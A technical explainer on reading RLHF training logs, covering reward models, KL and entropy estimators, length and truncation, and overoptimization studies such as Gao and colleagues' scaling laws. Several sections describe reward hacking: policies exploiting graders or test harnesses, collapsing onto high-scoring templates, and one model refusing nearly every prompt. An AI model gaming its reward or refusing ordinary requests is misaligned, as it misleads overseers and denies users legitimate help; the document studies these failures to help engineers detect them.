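# Failure signatures in RLHF training runs: reading reward, entropy, response length and task success together

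## What an RLHF run optimises and what it logs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper, used the method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended it to general instructions.

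The reward model only approximates what people want, and RLHF trains the language model to produce whatever raises the reward model's score. Reward can therefore rise while the answers get worse. For this reason, engineers also log quantities such as entropy, response length and task success. A failure signature is a pattern across these measurements, such as reward rising while responses get longer and become nearly identical.

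The policy is the language model being trained, and the reward model scores its responses. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken just before RL starts. The run measures how far the policy has moved from this copy.

### The reward model

A labeler sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring response y_w to response y_l depends only on the gap between their scores:

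P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training the reward model means minimising

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

over the labelers' comparisons, where y_w is the response they chose. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance, a gap of 1 to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A mean reward of 3 therefore means little by itself, and you can't use mean reward to rank runs with different reward models.

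The policy trains against an imperfect reward model for the whole run. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) openly reproduces OpenAI's summarisation work with reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On validation pairs, these models picked the summary that people preferred 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, respectively. Some of the shortfall is human disagreement (InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons), and the validation pairs came from a wider mix of models than the training pairs.

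### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts (512 in Huang and colleagues' runs). The policy writes a response to each prompt by sampling one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time from its own probabilities. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score, which is its output at the end-of-sequence token that marks the end of the response.

Next comes the penalty for drifting. For each token the trainer takes the log-probability under the policy, subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, multiplies the difference by a coefficient β and deducts the result from the reward. Over a whole response this gives

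R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Averaged over responses that the policy itself writes, the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. So the run as a whole maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Huang and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.05. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its output near the text on which the reward model was trained. The penalty helps deter collapse because KL divergence contains the policy's entropy with a minus sign, so penalising the divergence also rewards entropy.

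The last part of the step is the update. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the RL algorithm of classic RLHF, a separate value network predicts the reward still to come from each point in a response, and the advantage A measures how far the outcome beat that prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Both algorithms then raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the rest, within limits. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, the objective is

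E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

With ε at 0.2, a common setting, raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value on one batch does not increase the objective further. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, then replaced it with a newly sampled one. Their runs covered a million responses, or roughly 1,950 batches.

### The quantities in the log

In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes how reward, KL, entropy, length and clip fraction move in a healthy run. Lambert also gives illustrative numerical ranges but warns that they vary with model size, task and algorithm. The other trajectories below follow from the definitions.

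| Quantity | Formula | Usual course in a healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average of r(x, y) over the batch | Steady rise |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of r(x, y) over the batch | Stays clear of zero |
| KL from the reference model | Average of log π − log π_ref over sampled tokens, or its sum over a response | Gradual rise from zero |
| Token entropy | −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, averaged over tokens | Slow decline |
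| Perplexity of own responses | exp(average of −log π over sampled tokens) | Slow decline, along with entropy |
| Response length | Average number of tokens per response | Stable, or slightly up |
| Truncation rate | Responses that hit the length limit ÷ all responses | Low and flat |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens with ρ outside 1 ± ε | Moderate, above zero if the run reuses its batches |
| Held-out evaluation | For example win rate: comparisons won ÷ comparisons made | Rises along with reward |

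The table deliberately omits the training loss. This is the first thing to check in supervised learning, but Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its open-source library TRL warns that in RL the loss may fluctuate while performance improves.

### Entropy and KL, worked through

Suppose that at some point in a response the reference model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that after training the policy gives them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same. The entropy before training is

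−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

(a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Afterwards it is about 0.15 nats. Perplexity, the exponential of these figures, falls from 2.8 to 1.17, so the policy has gone from something like a choice among three equal options to hardly any choice at all. The KL divergence from the reference model is

0.97 ln(0.97/0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.3) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.2) ≈ 0.56 nats

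At 0.56 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL of 56 nats, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is 2.8 points of reward.

Both 0.56 per token and 56 per response are correct, but logs and papers use the same name for both kinds of figure, which are not directly comparable. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists two entropy metrics for the same run: one sums entropy over each response, and the other averages it per token. For the policy in the example, the sum would fall from 103 to 15 and the average from 1.03 to 0.15. The sum also depends on response length. If responses grew from 100 tokens to 300 while entropy per token halved, the sum would rise by half, and an engineer watching only that curve would wrongly conclude that the policy was exploring more.

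Averaging methods also differ. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages over the tokens in each response, then across responses, so every response has equal weight regardless of length. A plain average over all tokens in the batch gives longer responses more weight.

Training code can only estimate KL, because the exact value would require a sum over every possible response. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of the token the policy sampled. In the example, K1 is +0.66 on 97% of draws and −2.71 or −3.00 on the rest, for an average of 0.56. Single readings can therefore be negative, although the true KL never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes both this defect and the estimator's high variance.

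A KL estimate that stays below zero usually means a fault in sampling. Hugging Face attributes this to sampling only from the few most probable tokens or to enforcing a minimum length, which suppresses the end token. Because the reward is r − β KL, the policy can then increase its reward by making the estimate more negative, which may be easier than writing better answers.

Many GRPO implementations use another estimator, K3, defined as q − 1 − log q with q = π_ref/π. It has the same average as K1 and can't go negative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) attributes its popularity to its lower variance. K3 does have lower variance while the policy is near the reference model, but in the example above its standard deviation is nearly four times that of K1, because it is 0.18 on most draws and 11.3 or 16.0 on the rare ones. For a policy that has moved this far, a K3 curve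 would be low with occasional spikes.

The choice between the K1 and K3 estimators of KL also affects training. PPO-style RLHF puts the KL estimate into the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Shah and colleagues tried both estimators in both positions, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers in place of a reward model. K1 in the reward, the only combination with an unbiased gradient, was stable. K3 in the reward led to collapse, and K1 in the loss led to instability. K3 in the loss, which is the GRPO arrangement, trained stably despite its biased gradient. When a run collapses, the KL penalty is therefore a possible cause, as well as the reward.

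TRL's PPO trainer also logs an "approximate KL", which measures the policy's distance from its previous version, not from the reference model. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the KL coefficient β is zero by default, and the trainer logs no KL when β is zero.

Some decline in entropy is a normal part of learning, because a policy that has found better answers gives them more probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula from runs with automatically checked rewards, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy, so each drop in entropy leaves less room for further improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, attributes the decline to a loop in which RL reinforces successful responses, the distribution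 narrows, and the policy tries fewer alternatives. In one of its runs, with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The starting value is close to the final value in the three-token example, which is a good reason to compare entropy with its value at the start of the same run rather than with a number from another model.

### Length, truncation and clipping

Length and truncation belong together because the reward depends on the response reaching its end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues' reward models gave meaningful scores only at that token. At other positions their output was almost always negative and meaningless; in one sample response it ran between about −7 and −2 for most of the text and reached 0.65 at the end token. A response that hits the length limit has no end token, so its reward is undefined. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*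 (2025) lists frequent truncation as a distinct failure mode because it makes the reward model's scores unpredictable. The usual remedy is to give truncated responses a fixed penalty, which is −1 in Huang and colleagues' reconstruction of OpenAI's method.

Truncation also distorts the length curve. As more responses reach the limit, average length flattens out below it, which can look as though the policy has stabilised. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer helps by separately logging the average length of responses that ended before the limit. That average excludes the longest responses, so it needs to be read alongside the truncation rate.

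Several ordinary settings push length up or down regardless of quality. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that a KL penalty summed over tokens penalises longer responses more, and adds a length bonus to compensate. Loss averaging also matters. Lambert shows that dividing each response's loss by its own length gives the tokens of short responses larger gradients, whereas weighting all tokens in the batch equally can favour long responses. A padding bug can also raise length and mimic the failure signature. If the training code uses the end token as padding too, fine-tuning masks it out of the loss, and the policy never learns to end its responses.

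Clip fraction indicates step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes it as the share of tokens for which |ρ − 1| exceeds ε. This slightly overstates how often clipping takes effect, because the minimum in PPO's objective ignores the clip when a good token has become less likely or a bad one more likely. A clip fraction of zero can indicate a problem or simply result from the run's settings. Lambert counts it as unhealthy, and one of the bugs in the same lecture would produce it, because the code uses stale log-probabilities as the current ones and ρ stays at 1. But ρ also equals 1 by construction when a run makes a single update per batch, which is the default in Hugging Face's GRPO trainer.

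### Held-out evaluation, and why overoptimization is not overfitting

A held-out evaluation is any test of quality that is not used to compute the reward. OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training, measuring how often labelers preferred the model's responses to those of a fixed baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning only. It repeated the comparison with labelers who had produced none of the training data. Such tests are slow and expensive, so teams run them only periodically. Reward gets so much attention in large part because it is available at every step.

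Using the reward model to score the policy's responses to held-out prompts does not detect overoptimization, the stage of an RLHF run at which reward still rises but true quality falls. Held-out data is the standard guard against overfitting in supervised learning, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert explains the difference in *Over Optimization*. An overfitted model gets worse on new data by the measure it trained on, whereas an overoptimized policy does improve by that measure, but the measure was an imperfect guide to quality from the start.

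Take a reward model that overvalues confident phrasing. A policy that picks up the habit will use it on every prompt, seen or unseen, and collect the extra reward each time. Scores on the prompts set aside rise too, as Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, notes. An evaluation has to hold out the scorer, not just the prompts. (Overfitting can still enter one stage earlier. A reward model that has overfitted its comparison data is a worse scorer, and the policy will find the places where it is wrong.)

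Huang and colleagues saw this in their smallest models. Two runs at 1 billion parameters ended with KL of around 50 and 85 nats per response. Responses had at most 53 tokens, so this is at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token, well beyond the three-token example. At β = 0.05 the penalties came to about 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, but the reward model scored the responses so highly that the total after the penalty was still higher than in other runs. Hugging Face, whose PPO trainer follows Huang and colleagues' implementation, tells users that this total should keep going up if training works as intended. Both runs looked fine by that test, but GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

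The policy had started running whole sentences together without spaces, a clear decline in quality that anyone reading the samples would see without a judge. Some of the poor win rate could still come from disagreement between the judge, GPT-3.5, and the 1-billion-parameter reward models. They agreed on only about 40% of preference pairs, which is worse than chance, while the larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77%. In other runs, quality improves for a good while before it declines, a pattern that OpenAI researchers have traced using a large reward model in place of human judgement.

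### Runs with verifiable rewards

Much recent RL on language models uses a program instead of a reward model to compute the reward. For example, the program may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and return 1 or 0. With these verifiable rewards, the mean reward is the accuracy on the training problems, which makes the main curve much easier to interpret. Policies can still engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Lambert describes policies that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

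Entropy collapse, growing length, truncation and oversized updates can appear both in RLHF and in runs with verifiable rewards, since they arise from the policy and the update rule, whatever produces the reward. The best-documented cases of some of them come from runs with verifiable rewards. Drift into text that a reward model can't score reliably is specific to RLHF. Preventing that drift is one of the two reasons for a KL penalty, and it doesn't apply to runs with verifiable rewards, many of which now omit the penalty.

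The spread of rewards within a group matters more when the only scores are 0 and 1. If the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong, their standard deviation is zero, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to improving the policy. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs the share of samples with zero reward spread. A rising share can mean that the policy now reliably solves its training problems, or that its responses to each prompt have become so similar that they all succeed or all fail. The entropy curve is the first place to check which has happened.

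## OpenAI's experiment with a stand-in for human judgement: reward rises, quality peaks and falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a summarisation policy could optimise the reward model before people stopped liking the results. They trained policies with PPO against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some policies moved much further from the reference model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labelers' approval fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that labelers liked less.

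Three of these policies, with KL coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended roughly 4, 9 and 19 nats per summary from the reference model. Another reached 250 nats, and its summaries are obviously garbled. For a Reddit post complaining that a landlord hadn't repaired a broken fridge, its summary starts "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight samples that Stiennon and colleagues printed from this policy contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls". The rough gist of each post survives, but the policy has converged on one template that this reward model happened to score highly.

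The effect also appears without PPO or any other training. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n responses to a prompt and a scorer picks the one it rates highest, so a larger n optimises the score harder. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with their reward models and with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by any of the reward models.

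### Replacing the labelers with a reward model

Measuring such a curve precisely with human labelers is expensive because neighbouring policies differ only slightly, so each one needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labelers with a reward model. They describe overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score.

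Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the same responses with the gold model without using those scores in the optimisation. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect.

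To make the scores easier to compare, Gao and colleagues shifted them all so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. Proxy reward rose throughout, while gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell.

This pattern holds for averages over many prompts, but a single prompt may not follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy was given sets of responses to choose from. From 10 responses it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked one about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Reading a few samples at each checkpoint is a good way to catch gross failures like the landlord summary, but it won't show where the average gold score peaks.

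### The formulas, and where quality peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β d) for best-of-n

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient of the previous section.) Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly further optimisation works against it.

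To find the peak for RL, differentiate and set the result to zero:

R′(d) = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so gold reward peaks at d*. Putting d* into the formula gives a peak of β d*. For best-of-n, the same steps give d* = α/(2β) and a peak of α²/(4β).

Take α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are illustrative values and not fits from the paper. Then d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, the KL at the peak is about 20 nats, and gold reward there is about 1.8, or 1.8 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. The rest of the curve looks like this:

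| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

More than half the improvement comes within the first nat. Gold reward stays within 8% of its maximum between 10 and 40 nats, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little of it. But a run that continues for long enough ends up worse than it started.

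The position of the peak is much harder to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α fixed at 1, lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106, while raising β to 0.5 instead moves it to about 7. A KL limit that worked with one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another.

KL can also be converted into training time. In the PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Gold reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times d*. If both relations held exactly, a run whose quality peaked at step 1,000 would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

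Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, so the evidence for them is how well they predict new data. For best-of-n, where KL is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, they chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL test was weaker. They fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The RL formula is also unreliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the curve that a real run logs.

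### What moves the peak

With larger proxy reward models, quality peaked higher and later. In the RL fits, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A lower β raises d*, so the policy can move further before quality drops, and it gains more by doing so.

More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find as tidy a relation for the amount of data as they had for model size.

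Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They argue that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. While K is the smaller of the two, letting the policy move further helps. Once K exceeds ln M (up to a constant), the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and further movement only adds risk. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, the √ln M curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy a plain ln M curve did practically as well, so the square root is less certain than the general slowness of the growth.

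The growth is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labelling work by 500 but √ln M by only 1.4. The rule implies that each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 nats of extra KL. But Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted samples rather than training a policy, so that figure shouldn't be used directly in a PPO configuration.

KL grows much faster under PPO than under best-of-n. Best-of-n searches near the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the last one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both the improvement and the decline took far more KL under PPO, and some of PPO's movement may have no effect on either reward. KL is therefore misleading for comparing methods, though it is useful for following one method through a run. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brought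 the two methods closer together, although PPO started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak.

The larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL and showed nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

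The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against overoptimization. Surprisingly, when Gao and colleagues varied its strength, they found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run at 20 nats was no better than an unpenalised run at the same distance. The penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy partway along the same curve. It also raised the proxy reward at any given KL without raising the gold reward, so the logged reward made penalised runs look better than they were. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO runs at Fudan and ByteDance, covered in the next section, provide contrary evidence.

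Collecting new comparisons partway through and training a fresh reward model should help more. Suppose that k successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is higher than before by β d ln k. In the worked example, using two reward models over the same distance would add about 1.2 to the peak of 1.8. This is a calculation, not a result, since Gao and colleagues did not run the iterated version, and the formula must fail for large k because it doesn't hold at very small distances.

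### Why noise alone doesn't make quality fall

A natural explanation for the curve is that the reward model is noisy and the policy ends up selecting for noise. That accounts for part of it. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, and that both are normally distributed. Among responses with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

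If the error varies as much as the gold score does, the fraction is one half. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are on average 1 point above average on the gold score, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points above. The gap between the two scores widens as the proxy score rises, but the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, so higher proxy reward always means higher gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds approximately when the error is small and bounded instead of normal.

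Gold reward did fall in their experiments, so ordinary noise cannot be the only cause. One possibility is noise with heavy tails, where very large errors are common enough that an extreme score usually reflects an extreme error. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the policy, as it changed, wrote responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores for these responses stopped tracking quality. A feature associated with good answers in the training data, such as length (discussed in a later section), continues to earn reward after it stops improving the answers. On this view, ordinary noise explains why gold reward initially grows more slowly than proxy reward, and unfamiliar responses explain the β term that eventually brings gold reward down. If so, β improves with larger reward models because they judge unfamiliar text better.

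The experiment leaves out two ways a real run could go wrong. It involves no people, so it can't show a policy learning to write answers that labelers approve of but that don't serve what they want. It also doesn't cover a policy that strategically manipulates its scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones. The gold score may also make a policy look better than it is, because the gold model shares an architecture with the proxies and will miss any mistakes they have in common.

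### The same curve in later experiments

Overoptimization also appears in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the same Reddit summarisation task, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rate rose and then fell as the allowed KL increased. Policies with a loose KL constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

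They attribute this to the comparisons, which leave too much undetermined. Suppose a dataset contains two responses to a prompt, and labelers have preferred each of them once. DPO's loss requires only that the policy treat the two equally. The policy can do this by giving each a probability of 0.5, or by giving both almost no probability and putting nearly all of it on a third response that no labeler has seen.

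Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the logarithm. Policy size clearly mattered here, with the 1-billion-parameter policies overoptimizing almost at once and the 6.9-billion ones much less. This need not contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy doubles as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to win rate. Someone running DPO therefore has even less information for judging quality than someone running PPO.

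*Rubric Dropout* found the same curve in 2026 with a newer kind of reward. For tasks such as medical advice, some teams write a rubric for each prompt, have a language model judge which criteria a response meets, and use the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy this way with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini to compute the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score served as the gold score.

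Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. A second run, on science questions, peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600.

The gold score behind these two declines again comes from a model, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that was too harsh or too lenient by a fixed amount would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. A judge whose errors changed along with the policy could change the shape, so they also checked which criteria the cheaper judge was wrongly crediting. They found answers built from repeated headers and placeholder lists. The medical decline is fairly small: gold averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, three points below a peak that is the highest of many noisy readings. The science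 decline is far too large for noise to explain, but every late response in that run hit the length limit, and cut-off answers may account for some of it.

The paper is named after its remedy, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that no single shortcut earns reward every time. Leaving out about half of them reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, but the policy still peaked near step 200 and got worse afterwards.

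### Whether the decline is inevitable

An imperfect reward model need not eventually make a policy worse, even though the same shape appears under PPO, best-of-n, DPO and rubric rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses exactly as the gold reward does, so optimising it does no harm.

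That counterexample is somewhat trivial, since a constant offset is not a practical concern. A more realistic one follows from the theory behind Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, in which the proxy reward for each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons seen so far. With limited data, this proxy can be badly wrong about individual responses. But its errors average out for any policy that relies on the same comparisons, so that policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. Optimising this proxy harder therefore makes gold reward plateau rather than fall. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, especially on unfamiliar text.

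*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the shapes that the gold reward curve can take under best-of-n and related methods. Its main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows gold reward to rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Under the theorem's conditions, the curve changes direction at most once. That is plausible for a proxy that is reliable up to some score and unreliable above it, but a proxy that alternated between reliable and unreliable several times across its range could produce a curve with more turns.

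Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model's mistakes about the best responses do nearly all the damage, because optimisation pushes the policy towards those responses. They rank the starting policy's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and derive the average rank that the ideal KL-penalised policy would reach under different kinds of misjudgement. The table below applies their formula to three reward models: one that ranks every response correctly, one that reverses the order of the bottom half, and one that reverses the order of the top half.

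| KL (nats) | Proxy reward, all three | Gold: all correct | Gold: bottom half reversed | Gold: top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The two faulty reward models misrank equally many responses. Reversing the bottom half of the ranking does almost no harm, since the policy soon stops writing such responses. Reversing the top half produces the familiar rise and fall in quality, with nearly all the improvement gone by 3.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model must above all distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones. Accuracy on a validation set of ordinary pairs is a poor test of this ability, because few of those pairs include the very best responses.

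In this idealised case, proxy reward and KL are the same for all three reward models at every level of optimisation. An engineer who logged only those two curves could not tell the harmless fault from the harmful one, or either from a perfect reward model.

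## PPO runs at Fudan and ByteDance: healthy reward and loss, worse answers

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance ran plain PPO until it failed and recorded how the other training curves behaved. Their 7-billion-parameter model was derived from Meta's LLaMA, with extra pretraining on Chinese text and supervised fine-tuning on a million instruction samples. They had 8,000 prompts for harmlessness and 20,000 for helpfulness, and ran most of their experiments on a Chinese subset. The policy generated responses in batches of 128.

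Before PPO began, Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where the reward model's scores differed most from human preferences. In Chinese, it gave higher scores to noticeably longer answers that often contained invented facts. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, it scored a long biography with the wrong birth date above a short, correct answer. The reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well PPO would work with it. After 200 training steps, it was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO worked badly with the 200-step version.

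### The curves of the failed run

Reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, as they would in a successful run. But the win rate against the starting model did not rise with reward, and neither people nor GPT-4 found the higher-scoring responses better. KL and response length climbed, and the perplexity of the policy's own responses fell. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse". The policy settles into a few fixed patterns that get unusually high scores and uses them regardless of the prompt.

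*SuperHF* (2023), which tests a supervised alternative to PPO, gives an extreme example from a run without a KL penalty. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation could not continue because the user had violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every prompt in a set designed to provoke harmful answers. This reply can score well on harmlessness because it is safe, and a model that always gives it has very low perplexity.

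The loss gave no warning because PPO computes it from the reward model's scores and the value network's predictions, so any error in the scores carries over into the loss. A policy that repeats one pattern may help the loss converge, because its rewards are easier to predict.

Zheng and colleagues picked KL, length and perplexity by comparing runs that ended well with runs that ended badly. All three describe the policy's behaviour without relying on the reward model's scores. They could reveal a serious failure but not rank two policies of similar ability. Early in training, length and perplexity moved in much the same way under every PPO variant tested, including the stable ones. A rise in length is therefore weak evidence of collapse early in a run, but much stronger evidence if it continues late in the run while KL grows and perplexity falls.

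Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL in Anthropic's early RLHF runs. In rough theory, this is expected because, when the policy changes by a small amount δ, reward grows with δ and KL with δ². The relation was less steady in their smaller models, and Zheng and colleagues also found it weak in smaller models, which limits its use as a test for a 7-billion-parameter run.

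### A long tail in the reward scores

Mean reward doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Zheng and colleagues scored responses to a fixed sample of validation prompts at several points in training. The shape of the distribution stayed the same while the run was stable, but it developed a long tail of very high scores after pattern collapse.

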